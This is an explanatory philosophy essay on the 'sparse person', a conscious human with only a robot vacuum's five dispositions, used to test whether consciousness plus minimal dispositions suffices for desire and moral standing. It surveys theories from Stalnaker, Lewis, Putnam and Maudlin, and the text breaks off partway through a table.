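# Whether a Conscious Person with Very Few Dispositions Would Have Desires and Moral Standing

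## The thought experiment and the claim it tests

The sparse person is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind and ethics. She is an imagined human being who responds to the world in as few and as simple ways as a robot vacuum cleaner, but whose conscious experience is like anyone else's. The questions are whether she wants anything and whether she matters morally for her own sake. The case is meant to test the idea that a few simple tendencies amount to wanting something if the being that has them is conscious.

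A basic robot vacuum does five things:

- It drives forward, brushes turning, while the way is clear.
- It turns when its bumper touches something.
- It stays longer on a patch of floor where its sensor registers a lot of dirt.
- It backs away from a drop, such as the top of a staircase.
- It returns to its charging dock when the battery runs low.

Newer models also map rooms and take spoken commands, but the case uses the basic kind.

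Now suppose that a woman has exactly these tendencies and no others. She walks forward, sweeping, until she touches something, and then she turns. She lingers where the floor is dirty. She backs away from the edge of a staircase, and when her energy runs low she goes to one particular chair. She would do nothing else in any situation, even if the house caught fire or a friend called her name. She makes no plans and draws no conclusions, beyond whatever minimal processing the vacuum also does. But her experience is as full as an ordinary person's. She sees the grain of the floorboards, hears the traffic and smells the coffee in the next room. In variants of the case, she has rich thought with no outward expression, sparse thought with ordinary human feeling, or sparse thought with sensation and no feeling.

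### Definitions

A disposition is a tendency to do, think or feel something if certain circumstances arise, whether or not they ever do. A robot vacuum that never leaves a bungalow still has the disposition to back away from stairs. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish three kinds in *AI Wellbeing*. Behavioural dispositions are tendencies to act, cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter further mental states, such as inferences and plans, and phenomenal dispositions are tendencies to have conscious experiences. For example, someone who believes that the milk is sour will tend to pour it away, conclude that she needs to go to the shop, and feel disgust at the thought of drinking it.

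When the sparse person is said to have "few dispositions", this always means few dispositions to act and think. She must have many phenomenal dispositions, because anyone with human-like experience would feel warm near a fire and see red if a tomato rolled past. The distinction matters because theories of desire differ over which dispositions count. *Artificial Persons* (2026), a paper on whether certain moral capacities require sentience, explains that some theories take desiring a thing to be a disposition to bring it about, while others take it to be a disposition to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. On the second kind of theory, the sparse person might have many desires unrelated to her five ways of moving about.

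A phenomenal state is a conscious experience, a state there is something it is like to be in. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, lists several varieties: sensory experience, such as seeing and hearing; affective experience, such as pleasure, pain, happiness and sorrow; and the experience of thinking and of acting. Here, "affect" means experience that feels good or bad. Writers often use "sentience" in this context, but some mean any consciousness and others mean only affect, so "consciousness" and "affect" are clearer terms.

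A desire is a state of wanting something to be the case, and events can fulfil or frustrate it. This definition leaves open what wanting consists in, because theories of desire differ on that.

A welfare subject is a being whose life can go better or worse for it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that growing is in some sense good for a plant, but they deny that this gives the plant wellbeing. Likewise, a vacuum with clean filters is in good working order but has no wellbeing. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, defines moral standing as belonging to an individual who matters morally in their own right and for their own sake. Chalmers prefers the term "moral status" and allows for degrees of it. A being has full status if it matters as much as ordinary humans do and in the same way, and partial status if it matters to any extent. Someone who smashes a vacuum may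 wrong its owner but, on the ordinary view, does not wrong the vacuum.

### Four beings compared

The case varies how many dispositions a being has and whether it is conscious, which gives four beings. One is a philosophical zombie, which in Chalmers's account is as much like a conscious creature as possible but lacks consciousness. A zombie may be a physical duplicate of a human or a duplicate only in function or behaviour. This case requires only that the zombie share an ordinary human's tendencies to act and think.

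| | Without consciousness | With human-like consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| **Few behavioural and cognitive dispositions** | Robot vacuum | Sparse person |
| **Many behavioural and cognitive dispositions** | Philosophical zombie | Ordinary human |

The sparse person and the vacuum have the same dispositions, but only she is conscious. If she has desires and the vacuum has none, consciousness accounts for the difference. An ordinary human is also conscious but has a larger repertoire of dispositions, so comparing the sparse person with an ordinary human shows what the larger repertoire contributes. The sparse person and the zombie differ in both consciousness and dispositions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either.

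The zombie and the ordinary human also differ only in consciousness. Chalmers uses this pair in a version of the trolley problem where a runaway trolley will kill either one conscious human or five zombies. Many people, Chalmers included, judge that one should save the human. This judgement concerns moral standing, and it shows at most what consciousness adds to a full human set of dispositions. It would be a mistake to assume the same result for a set of only five, because consciousness might make a difference when added to many dispositions but not when added to few. Only a comparison of the vacuum with the sparse person can test whether that is so.

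Some philosophers doubt that zombies are possible. Veit objects in *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?* that, on most leading theories of consciousness, having the complete functional organisation of a human is enough to make a being conscious. If so, the zombie cell of the table is empty. That would not affect the test of the sufficiency claim, which uses only the vacuum, the sparse person and the ordinary human.

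Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a case that nearly reverses that of the sparse person, who has full experience but few dispositions. They take a zombie with all of a human's dispositions and add a single unchanging experience, a uniform white visual field. They judge that this makes no difference to the zombie's wellbeing, and that a constant mild pleasure would not either. Veit agrees about the white field but thinks the pleasure would be enough to make the zombie a welfare subject. He adds that the pleasure seems idle because it has no connection with anything the zombie wants or does. He argues that if an agent felt motivated while pursuing a goal and satisfied when it succeeded, people would judge that success made its life better.

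The exchange is about wellbeing, but it also shows that adding consciousness to a set of dispositions can mean two things. The sparse person might feel weary, go to her chair and feel relief as she sits down. Or she might go to the chair and sit down while enjoying the smell of coffee and feeling nothing about the chair. She is conscious and behaves the same way in both cases. The plain sufficiency claim requires only that the person with the dispositions be conscious, so it implies that she has desires in the second case as much as in the first. A defender who finds this hard to believe can adopt a narrower claim, that the experiences must also relate to what the dispositions are for.

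### Why consciousness might seem to be the missing part

The sufficiency claim is an attempt to repair a popular theory of desire. In 1984, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defined desiring something as tending to act in ways that would produce it if one's beliefs were true. This definition does not mention consciousness, and it seems to fit the vacuum. When the dirt sensor registers a dirty patch, the vacuum stays there, which tends to produce a clean floor if the sensor is right. So if a sensor reading can stand in for a belief, the vacuum wants a clean floor. By the same reasoning, it wants to recharge when its battery runs low.

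Other simple systems also fit theories of this kind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that, on theories like Stalnaker's, a simple program that learns from rewards could count as having beliefs if it responded to changes around it in ways that promoted its goals. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report on the moral standing of AI systems, similarly observes that a definition of agency broad enough to include anything that learns and pursues goals will include very simple programs that play tic-tac-toe. A basic vacuum narrowly misses that definition because it does not learn.

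Few people accept the result that a vacuum wants a clean floor in the way its owner does. Someone who likes the theory but rejects this result has to add a condition, such as complexity. Nye and Yoldas (2021), in *Artificial Moral Patients*, argue that we owe duties of care only to true intentional systems (those that really have states such as belief and desire), and that such systems are systematically flexible. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a spectrum of behavioural complexity from microbes and inanimate objects to adult humans. They doubt that even an earthworm is complex enough for talk of beliefs and desires to be useful, since simpler mechanical or neurological explanations of its behaviour probably exist.

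The blog post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot that fires a laser at whatever its camera registers as blue. The post concludes that the robot carries out a behaviour and has no goal, although an observer would naturally think its goal is to rid the world of blue things. When a projector throws a blue hologram into the room, the robot shoots the hologram repeatedly and ignores the projector. It does nothing to stop someone from fitting a lens that inverts its colours, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things. Similarly, if a faulty sensor registers dirt on a spotless floor, the vacuum will stay there and scrub. The post then gives the robot human-level intelligence in a side module that has no influence on the laser, and the robot goes on shooting exactly as before. This version of the robot is close to the sparse person in structure, except that it has intelligence where the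 sparse person has experience.

The other candidate repair is to require consciousness. On this view, the vacuum's five dispositions would be enough for desire if the machine also had experiences. The idea is attractive because it avoids having to choose a point on the spectrum at which desire begins, where any choice looks arbitrary. It also fits the way people treat simple creatures. A newborn does little more than cry, root and suck, yet people readily say that she wants milk, and they would not say so of a machine that did the same three things.

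Some philosophers hold on other grounds that desire requires consciousness. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* describes a view on which beliefs and desires involve conscious feelings about how the world is and how it ought to be. This view supports the sufficiency claim less than it may seem to, because it makes consciousness necessary for desire, and many other things may be necessary too. By Mogensen's account, the mainstream view is that desires do not need consciousness. If that is right, and the vacuum lacks desires, something other than its lack of consciousness must explain why.

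### The argument

Set out in steps, the reasoning that leads from the vacuum to the sparse person runs as follows.

1. A robot vacuum has a small set of behavioural and cognitive dispositions, and it has no desires.
2. Consciousness is the only thing missing: together with those dispositions, it would be enough for desire.
3. Therefore, any conscious being with that set of dispositions has desires. (This is the sufficiency claim.)
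4. The sparse person is conscious and has that set of dispositions.
5. Therefore, the sparse person has desires.

Anyone who thinks that the person in the thought experiment clearly wants nothing must reject a premise. A strict follower of Stalnaker will already have rejected the first premise, and will say that the vacuum does have desires, though very thin ones. Someone who thinks that human-like experience cannot exist without human-like thought will reject the fourth. Everyone else must reject the second, and the complexity repair is then the obvious alternative.

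The opposite verdict is harder to interpret. Suppose the sparse person has a headache, and it seems obvious that she wants it to stop. This would be a desire, but none of her five dispositions has anything to do with headaches, so the example supports the idea that pain brings a desire with it, whatever the sufferer tends to do. The case supports the sufficiency claim only if she wants the things her dispositions are directed at, such as a clean floor or a rest in the chair. One way to check is to imagine her without the five dispositions, motionless but with the same experiences. If she seems to want just as much, the dispositions contributed nothing, and the sufficiency claim is true only because consciousness was enough without them.

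### Desire and moral standing as separate questions

According to a familiar argument, which Chalmers presents as an objection to his own views, a creature without desires has no interests, and a creature without interests has no moral standing. Anyone who accepts this argument and is sure that the sparse person has moral standing will conclude that she has desires.

The inference is unsafe because she may matter for another reason, which is that she can suffer. Chalmers holds firmly that the capacity for affect is sufficient for moral standing. On that view, a sparse person who feels pain has standing, whatever desire turns out to be. A defender of the familiar argument could reply that suffering involves desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini survey theories on which an experience is pleasant because its subject desires it, and on a matching theory, pain would be an experience that its subject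 wants to be rid of. Even so, that desire would be about the pain. A bystander who sees her fall and hurries to help has good reason to think that she matters, but has not learned whether she wanted to reach the chair.

Showing that the sparse person has desires would not settle whether she has moral standing. Mogensen notes that there are good philosophical reasons to think corporations have beliefs and desires of their own, although it seems incredible that a corporation matters morally for its own sake. He also distinguishes desires that move us to get something, for whatever reason, from desires that involve finding it attractive, and argues that only fulfilling the second kind could plausibly make a life go better. The sparse person's tendency to return to her chair might be a desire of the first kind even if the chair doesn't appeal to her at all.

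## Whether such a person is possible

The sparse person can test the sufficiency claim only if her description makes sense, which depends on what "few dispositions" means. It means that five simple rules are enough to predict her behaviour. The measure is the number of rules because someone could split "backs away from a drop" into thousands of dispositions, one for each staircase in the world, even though a single rule predicts them all. The phrase cannot apply to her phenomenal dispositions, since she has as many of those as anyone.

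Conscious thinking is harder to reconcile with having so few dispositions. Suppose it strikes her that today is Tuesday, and then that the bins go out today. If the first thought led her to the second, she drew a conclusion, and someone who can draw that conclusion can normally draw others like it. She would then have cognitive dispositions that a vacuum lacks. She could lack them only if her thought-like experiences followed one another without any of them leading to the next.

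It isn't clear that this would still be the experience of thinking. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, does separate the experience of a thought from its content. An exact copy of someone's brain, just brought into existence, might be unable to think about water because it has never had contact with water. Yet it would probably have the same experience as the original when pondering the fact that ice is made of water. But the copy also has all the original's tendencies to reason, so the example doesn't show that the experience could survive without them. It is simplest to leave the experience of thinking out of the sparse person's life and ask whether she could have human-like sensation and feeling.

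### Absent and masked dispositions

A disposition can seem to be missing when something merely stops it from showing. A wine glass in bubble wrap would survive a fall, but it is still fragile, and without the wrap it would break. A steel cup would survive the same fall because it isn't fragile. Philosophers say the wrap masks the glass's fragility. Similarly, a robot vacuum with a sock jamming its wheels still has the disposition to back away from stairs, but one with no drop sensor lacks that disposition.

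One can tell the two apart by removing the obstacle, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the response appears. This test is harder to apply to people, because the obstacle may be inside them. A woman with her jaw wired shut is still disposed to answer when a friend calls. If instead brain damage has destroyed her capacity to understand the call or decide to answer it, she no longer has the disposition. If she decides to answer but a severed nerve stops the signal from reaching her jaw, it is debatable whether she still has the behavioural disposition, but she certainly has the cognitive one.

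### Three versions of the case

There are three ways to fill in the story:

- In the blocked version, she thinks as richly as anyone, but almost none of it comes out in what she does. When her friend calls, she recognises the voice, wonders what is wrong and resolves to answer, and she goes on sweeping.
- In the feeling version, her thought and action are both sparse, but she has human-like affect. If she touches a hot stove, it hurts as much as it would hurt anyone. She doesn't pull her hand away or think about how to make the pain stop.
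- In the sensory version, her thought and action are again sparse, and she has sensation without affect. She feels the heat of the stove, and it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

The blocked version is a contrast case because the blocked person has all her cognitive dispositions, but something masks the behaviour they would normally produce. Similar cases include locked-in syndrome, in which a conscious patient can hardly move, and the philosopher Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary beings who hope for sunshine but cannot act. If the blocked person seems to want to answer her friend, that isn't evidence for the sufficiency claim, because she has far more dispositions than a vacuum does.

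The sparse person is fully conscious but does not make plans or draw conclusions. Many people asked to imagine a fully conscious woman who does almost nothing will mistakenly picture someone who is trapped in her own body and longs to get out, but that woman still makes plans and draws conclusions.

### Pain without pain behaviour

On some theories, the feeling version is a contradiction. Around 1930, the logical behaviourists proposed that all talk about minds was really talk about actual or possible behaviour. On their view, being in pain is nothing more than wincing, crying out, pulling away and being ready to do such things. In *Brains and Behavior*, Putnam (1965) attacks a weaker descendant of this view, on which statements about pain don't translate into statements about behaviour but still entail some of them because of what "pain" means.

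Putnam imagines a community of "super-spartans", who have trained themselves for years to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't wince or sweat, and they report agony in pleasant, even voices. A behaviourist could reply that their children still scream, so Putnam supposes that after millions of years the children are born sharing the adults' convictions. In his last version, the "super-super-spartans" won't even talk about pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may think that he will scream if the pain goes on for another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. He knows he is in pain but does nothing that would show it.

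The behaviourist might answer that the tendency to scream is still there and that willpower masks it. But the mask consists of the sufferer's beliefs and aims, and the behaviourist was supposed to explain mental states without relying on other mental states. Putnam concludes that pain leads to behaviour only in combination with a person's beliefs, desires and attitudes. The fact that someone is in pain implies nothing about how they will behave, or even how they will normally behave.

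If super-spartans are possible, logical behaviourism is false. But super-spartans still have dispositions to show pain, which they suppress themselves. Unlike the sparse person, they dislike their pain and work hard to resist an urge to scream.

A more general point of Putnam's does help the feeling version. He compares pain to a disease such as multiple sclerosis. Doctors first identify a disease by its usual symptoms, but the disease causes those symptoms and might not produce them in unusual conditions. Putnam holds that pain is likewise the usual cause of wincing and crying out, and that there could be worlds in which it causes no responses at all.

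In such a world it might be hard to know who was in pain. Putnam imagines that scientists detect waves from the super-super-spartans' brains and decode them into English sentences that reveal their hidden thoughts. A person in the feeling version has no such thoughts. The only evidence of her pain would be that parts of her brain resembled those of other people in pain, and a sceptic could point to the parts that differed.

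### Functionalism and mad pain

Analytic functionalists agree with behaviourists that the meaning of "pain" ties it to causes and effects, but they include effects inside the mind. Lewis, in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, defines mental states by their place in common-sense psychology, the everyday theory people use to explain one another. In that theory, pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that causes distress, a wish for it to end and attempts to escape. A super-spartan's pain still has most of these effects. In the feeling version, the state has almost none of them, so on a simple functionalist theory it isn't pain.

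Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, answers the objection that functionalism leaves out how pain feels. He argues that being in pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of how it feels.

The paper to which he added the postscript sets two tests for such a theory. One is a madman whose pain makes him think about mathematics and snap his fingers, and who has no inclination to stop it. The other is a Martian who reacts to injury as people do, although the state inside him that produces the reactions is physically quite unlike anything in a human brain. Lewis wanted a theory on which both of them are in pain. His solution was that a state is pain for someone if it plays the role of pain in most members of the appropriate population. Four things make a population appropriate:

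1. It is our own.
2. The individual belongs to it.
3. The individual is not exceptional in it.
4. It is a natural kind, such as a species.

The blog post *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011) works out what this implies. An ordinary person meets all four conditions, the Martian fails only the first, and the madman fails only the third. A mad Martian would fail both. Since he too could presumably be in pain, belonging to a natural kind in which the state plays the right role must be enough for pain.

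On Lewis's account, the feeling version is possible, provided that the sparse person is human and her brain goes into the state that plays the role of pain in most humans. But there could not be a whole species like her, because if all its members responded to injury as she does, no state would play the role of pain in that population, and none of them would feel pain.

The blog post shows how strange it is for pain to depend on other people. Suppose a brain state plays the role of pain in most people but the role of hunger in a few. When one of the few is in that state, he is in pain, because the state is pain for the majority. If a genocide killed the majority, his state would become hunger, although nothing inside him had changed. Most people would expect whether someone hurts to depend only on what is happening inside them.

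Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, also applies his solution to beliefs and desires, which complicates the thought experiment. Suppose the sparse person's brain enters the state that, in most people, plays the role of wanting coffee. By Lewis's reasoning, she wants coffee, even though she would never reach for it. But this desire would come from her likeness to other people rather than from her five dispositions, so it would not support the sufficiency claim.

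Combining the sparse person with Lewis's views has another odd result. He holds that knowing what it is like to taste Vegemite consists in being able to recognise the taste, imagine it and predict, for example, whether one would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. These abilities all involve cognitive dispositions that she lacks, so she could taste Vegemite every morning without ever knowing what it is like.

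### Whether feelings carry dispositions with them

Someone may accept Putnam's point about causes and still suspect that pain, by its nature, disposes people to act. In *Powerful Qualities, Phenomenal Properties, and AI*, Coates (2023) sets out the intuitive view that an experience is pain because of how it feels, and that people in pain are disposed to take painkillers partly because they are in pain. Whether both claims can be true depends on how properties in general relate to dispositions.

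On one account, a property's nature consists entirely of the dispositions it gives to whatever has it. Being electrically charged, for example, is just being disposed to attract and repel other charged things. If pain is like this, and its dispositions are tendencies to act and think, no one could have pain without those tendencies, and the feeling version is impossible. On the opposite account, properties do nothing by themselves, and laws of nature connect them to their effects. The same pain could then have no effects if the laws were different.

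Coates defends a position between these. He holds that the nature of pain is purely how it feels, but that this feeling helps explain why people in pain are disposed to act as they do. He compares pain to the shape of a billiard ball, which tends to roll down a slope partly because it is round, but also because of its rigidity and mass. A ball of wet dough is just as round but sticks where it lands. By the same reasoning, the sparse person could have the pain but lack something else needed to pull her hand away from a stove. The feeling version is then possible, as long as what she lacks is some other part of her psychology and her pain is unchanged.

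### Workspaces, self-representation and dualism

Two well-known scientific theories of consciousness would require more of her. One is global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, making it available to systems such as those for memory, planning and speech. The sparse person would consciously smell the coffee only if the smell reached such systems. If the systems could do nothing with it, it is doubtful that her brain would have broadcast anything. If they could use it to form memories and plans, she would have the cognitive dispositions that the case denies her. A defender of the case could give her a tiny workspace that served only her five ways of behaving. But those behaviors depend on obstacles, dirt, drops and low energy, so it is hard to see why she would be conscious of coffee.

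Higher-order theories require less. On these theories, a mental state is conscious if the person represents herself as being in it. She consciously smells coffee, for example, because she also registers, in some way, that she is smelling it. Someone with human-like experience would do this constantly, and each act of registering is a further mental state, so strictly speaking she would have many cognitive dispositions. But these need not lead to anything more, and her thinking could consist almost entirely of keeping track of her own sensations. She would then be close to the sparse person the case describes, though not an exact match.

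Defenders of the case can also question whether such theories apply to every possible conscious being. Human brains may produce experience through a broadcasting system, but there may be other ways to produce it.

Dualists, who think that experience is something over and above physical processes, can most easily accept that such a person is possible. On most versions of dualism, laws of nature connect experiences to brains, and different laws could have connected the same experiences to circuits as simple as a vacuum cleaner's. Putnam denies that dualism is the only alternative to materialism, but he agrees with dualists that the idea of pain without pain behaviour involves no contradiction. Anyone who thinks zombies are possible, with a full set of dispositions and no experience, would need a special reason to deny that experience could exist with few dispositions. However, dualism doesn't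 guarantee that the sparse person could exist in our world. If pain causes people to pull their hands away, a sparse person who feels pain may require laws unlike the actual ones.

### Maudlin's argument about unused responses

At any given moment, an ordinary person isn't using most of the dispositions that the sparse person lacks. A woman who spends a quiet afternoon sweeping, for example, doesn't use her capacity to flee from a fire. If that capacity makes no difference to how the afternoon feels, perhaps she could lose it, along with many others, without any change in her experience.

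Maudlin's argument gives some support to this idea. Its target is computationalism about consciousness, which Klein, in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, describes as the thesis that being the right kind of computer is enough to be conscious. Maudlin argues that three claims cannot all be true:

1. Any machine that runs a certain program on a certain input has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
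2. Nothing has that experience unless it is performing a computation that isn't trivial.
3. What someone experiences at a time depends only on the physical activity going on at that time.

Maudlin starts with a machine named Klara, which runs the program. Klara stores its data in a row of water troughs, each either full or empty, and checks, fills and drains them as the program requires. Because the input is fixed, Maudlin can work out in advance which troughs Klara will visit and what it will do at each. He then rearranges the troughs in the order of the visits. Where Klara would return to a trough, he puts a second one at the later place in the row and connects the two with a pipe.

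A much simpler device can now do the same work. An arm travels along the row once, filling and draining the right troughs as it passes. It makes exactly the changes that Klara would make, but it would make them whatever the troughs contained. Because it doesn't respond to the data, any computation it performs is trivial, and by the second claim it has no toothache.

Maudlin then puts a float in each trough and chains it to a separate copy of Klara. A block of wood holds each copy still at the appropriate step of the program. If the water in a trough were at the wrong level, the float would move, the chain would pull out the block, and that copy of Klara would take over from the arm. Unlike the arm alone, the whole assembly, which Maudlin names Olympia, would respond correctly to any input. It is therefore running the program, and by the first claim it has a toothache.

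On the actual input, however, every trough holds what it should, so the floats stay where they are, the chains hang slack and the copies of Klara never move. If someone unhooked all the chains, exactly the same things would happen. So by the third claim, unhooking them cannot affect the toothache. But with the chains unhooked, only the arm's trivial procedure is left, and by the second claim the toothache should be gone.

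Maudlin keeps the third claim and gives up computationalism. He compares Olympia to a pinball machine. Taking out pins the ball never touches changes where a different shot would have gone, but not what happens on this one. He also imagines Olympia's chains slowly rusting until they are too weak to pull out the blocks. A computationalist has to say that the toothache stops at that moment, although nothing has moved. If two recordings showed every neuron in a brain firing exactly the same way, scientists would infer that the person had the same experience both times, even if a connection that neither episode used had broken in between.

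Suppose that a surgeon removes every connection in the sweeping woman's brain that won't be active this afternoon. If the third claim is true, the afternoon will feel the same to her, although she has lost most of her dispositions. This supports the possibility of rich experience with few dispositions, but the woman isn't quite the sparse person. She has lost the capacity to feel heat if a fire breaks out, whereas the sparse person keeps her senses. Moreover, the surgeon can remove only idle connections. If feeling pain involves active preparation to pull away, or an active shift of attention, that activity has to stay.

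Maudlin says that his argument does not make dispositions irrelevant to consciousness, and that the right computational structure may still be necessary for it. This is hard to reconcile with the third claim, since the surgeon could destroy much of that structure without changing any of the afternoon's activity.

### The computationalist reply

Computationalists can reject the third claim and hold that the unused responses are essential. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of states, and someone could pair each state with a step that a program takes on one particular input. The rock still isn't running the program, because it isn't disposed to go through the steps the program would take on a different input. On this view, unused responses distinguish a computer from a rock, so removing them could also remove an experience.

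In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a rejoinder to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) sides with Maudlin. He claims that, over a limited period, every open system (one that exchanges energy with its surroundings) goes through the same sequence of states as a program does on a given input. If so, he thinks, no one can explain experience in functional terms. Klein points out that Maudlin's argument doesn't depend on claims of this kind. Olympia, unlike the rock, has the right unused responses.

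Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, defends computationalism in another way. She argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm, which is a procedure for working something out, and the computations that actually take place. She thinks a computational theory of consciousness is still viable once this difference is clear.

Computationalists can use the idea of masking to reply to one of Maudlin's examples. He imagines hanging a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy of Klara, so that the gears would jam if a chain pulled out the wood. In his view, the metal takes away Olympia's unused responses, and a computationalist must say that the metal ends the toothache even though it touches nothing. But the computationalist could say that the metal only masks the responses, as bubble wrap masks the fragility of a glass, and that the toothache continues. This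 reply would not work if someone removed the copies of Klara.

Even if experience requires unused responses, the sparse person may be possible, depending on which ones it requires. Seeing a red tomato may require only that she would have seen green if the tomato had been unripe, and she can keep all responses of that sort. If it also requires a readiness to make plans and draw conclusions, she can't see the tomato as other people do, and only the blocked version remains.

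### Where the versions survive

Apart from logical behaviourists, defenders of all these views can accept the blocked version. They differ over the other two.

| View | Feeling version | Sensory version |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalism based on the individual's own responses | Impossible, because pain would lack most of its role | Doubtful, because seeing and hearing normally inform beliefs |
| Lewis's functionalism | Possible for an unusual human, but not for a whole species | Possible for an unusual human, but not for a whole species |
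| Global workspace theory | Probably impossible | Probably impossible |
| Higher-order theories | Nearly possible, with constant representation of her own feelings | Nearly possible, with constant representation of her own sensations |
| Computationalism | Possible if pain needs no readiness to plan or act | Possible if responses within the senses are enough |
| Experience depends only on current activity | Possible if pain needs no activity of thinking or acting | Possible if sensation needs no such activity |
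| Dualism | Possible, perhaps only under different laws | Possible, perhaps only under different laws |

The sensory version is somewhat easier to defend, because pain seems more closely tied to action than the sight of a floorboard does.

If neither version is possible, the sufficiency claim could still apply to a creature with a vacuum's dispositions and much dimmer experience than a human's. The example gives the sparse person human-like experience so that she has plenty of what the vacuum lacks. If she would still want nothing, a creature that felt only faint warmth would be no more likely to have desires.

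An impossible case can also show what someone takes a concept to depend on. McLaughlin and Rose, in *On the Matter of Robot Minds*, write that a broomstick would have moral rights if a witch's spell made it sentient. They add that nobody can cast such a spell, but the example still shows that they base moral rights on sentience. Similarly, a reader might judge that the person in the feeling version wants her pain to stop, and that the person in the sensory version wants nothing. That reader's concept of desire is more closely connected with affect than with consciousness in general.

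Such a judgement is evidence about the concept of desire, but it may not reveal what desire is. A chemist in 1700 could imagine water with no hydrogen in it, because people identified water by how it looked, tasted and flowed. Being able to imagine this was evidence of how people thought of water, but not of what water was made of.

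## Desire as a disposition to act

According to the most widely held theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, finds the thought of tea pleasant, keeps thinking about it and judges that having it would be good. On this theory, only the tendency to get tea is essential to her desire. The thoughts and feelings usually accompany it, but Nora could want tea without them.

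Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use "narrow dispositionalism" for the view that desires depend only on tendencies to act and think, and "wide dispositionalism" for the view that they also depend on tendencies to have experiences. To support the narrow view, they imagine an advanced alien species making contact with humanity. People could plausibly know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. The example is persuasive partly because advanced aliens would do so many different things, so it doesn't show that a being with only five dispositions could want anything.

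### Defining belief and desire together

Stalnaker (1984) defines desire and belief in terms of each other. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. Stanley quotes both definitions in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*.

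Desires and beliefs are defined partly in terms of each other, so nobody can work out what a person wants without also working out what she believes. If Nora goes to the kitchen, she may want tea and believe that the tea is there, or she may want to avoid a guest and believe that the kitchen is empty. To identify her desires, we have to find a set of beliefs and desires that fits everything she is disposed to do.

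By the first half of the definition, the vacuum wants a clean floor if its sensor reading can count as a belief. By the second half, it can, because when the sensor registers dirt, the vacuum acts in a way that would clean the floor if the patch were dirty. The vacuum therefore believes that the patch is dirty, and if the sensor is faulty and the floor is spotless, that belief is false. By the same reasoning, the vacuum also wants to get past obstacles, avoid falling and recharge.

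The sparse person is disposed to linger and sweep where the floor is dirty. She does this when something signals to her that there is dirt, and sweeping tends to clean the floor. The grain of the floorboards and the smell of coffee play no part in this. She therefore has the same few desires as the vacuum, and she would keep them all if she lost consciousness but went on sweeping.

A narrow dispositionalist can therefore agree that the sparse person has desires, and so accept the sufficiency claim, but not because the person is conscious. On this theory the vacuum already has those desires, so the agreement doesn't help someone who thinks that consciousness is what the vacuum lacks.

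Stalnaker describes belief and desire as states of a "potentially rational agent", and that phrase might change the result. If being potentially rational requires a capacity to draw conclusions, then the vacuum has no desires, and neither does the sparse person, since she cannot reason even though she has experiences.

### Belief-guided action and direction of fit

The simplest action-based theory counts too many dispositions as desires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a woman who stutters is disposed to act in a way that brings about stuttering, but she doesn't want to stutter. Many philosophers therefore prefer a version that Michael Smith has defended, on which wanting something is being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. If Nora wants tea, she is disposed to put the kettle on, go to a café or ask a friend, depending on which she believes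 is likely to get her some.

Smith explains the difference between belief and desire in terms of "direction of fit". Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, finds the notion in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and credits John Searle with making it common. Anscombe's example is a man shopping with a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's notes. If the man's list says "butter" and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. Beliefs are like the detective's notes, and desires are like the shopping list.

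Smith puts this in terms of dispositions. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge tends to lose that belief on opening the fridge and seeing none, whereas someone who wants there to be milk in the fridge tends to keep wanting it and to go to the shop.

The vacuum partly fits this picture. Its dirt reading goes away when the dirt does, as a belief should, while its tendency to linger on dirty patches persists when it detects dirt, as a desire for a clean floor should. But the vacuum has only one way of dealing with dirt. A generous reader of Smith could say that it does whatever it believes will clean the floor, since lingering is the only method it has any belief about. A stricter reader would say that "whatever" implies an ability to pursue one goal by different means. The sparse person also has only one method, so, like the vacuum, she wants a clean floor on the generous reading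 but not on the strict one.

Even a disposition to act that is guided by belief may not be a desire. The philosopher Dennis Stampe describes a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The belief itself may dispose him to serve that way, although he wants to avoid double-faulting. Ruth Millikan's and David Papineau's theories avoid this problem by treating a desire as a state whose biological function is to produce action. The player's belief doesn't have the function of making him double-fault.

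This has an odd consequence if the sparse person has a human brain. A state of her brain might have the function of making her eat even though it never does, just as a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood. She would then want food, but only because of what such states did for her ancestors. Her five dispositions would play no part in that desire, as with the desires she would have on Lewis's account.

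### What exactly she wants

If the vacuum wants something, we should be able to say what it wants. Its behaviour is consistent with wanting a clean floor, wanting its sensor to detect no dirt, or wanting to keep moving.

| What the vacuum does | If it wants a clean floor | If it wants a quiet sensor | If it wants to keep moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives forward | To find more dirt to remove | To find dirt that could set off the sensor later | Because driving is moving |
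| Turns at obstacles | To reach the rest of the floor | To reach the rest of the floor | To avoid getting stuck |
| Stays on dirty patches | To remove the dirt | To stop the sensor registering dirt | To remove dirt that could clog its wheels |
| Backs away from drops | Because a broken vacuum can't clean | Because a fall could jam the sensor on | Because a broken vacuum can't move |
| Returns to its dock | To clean again later | To remove more dirt later | To move again later |

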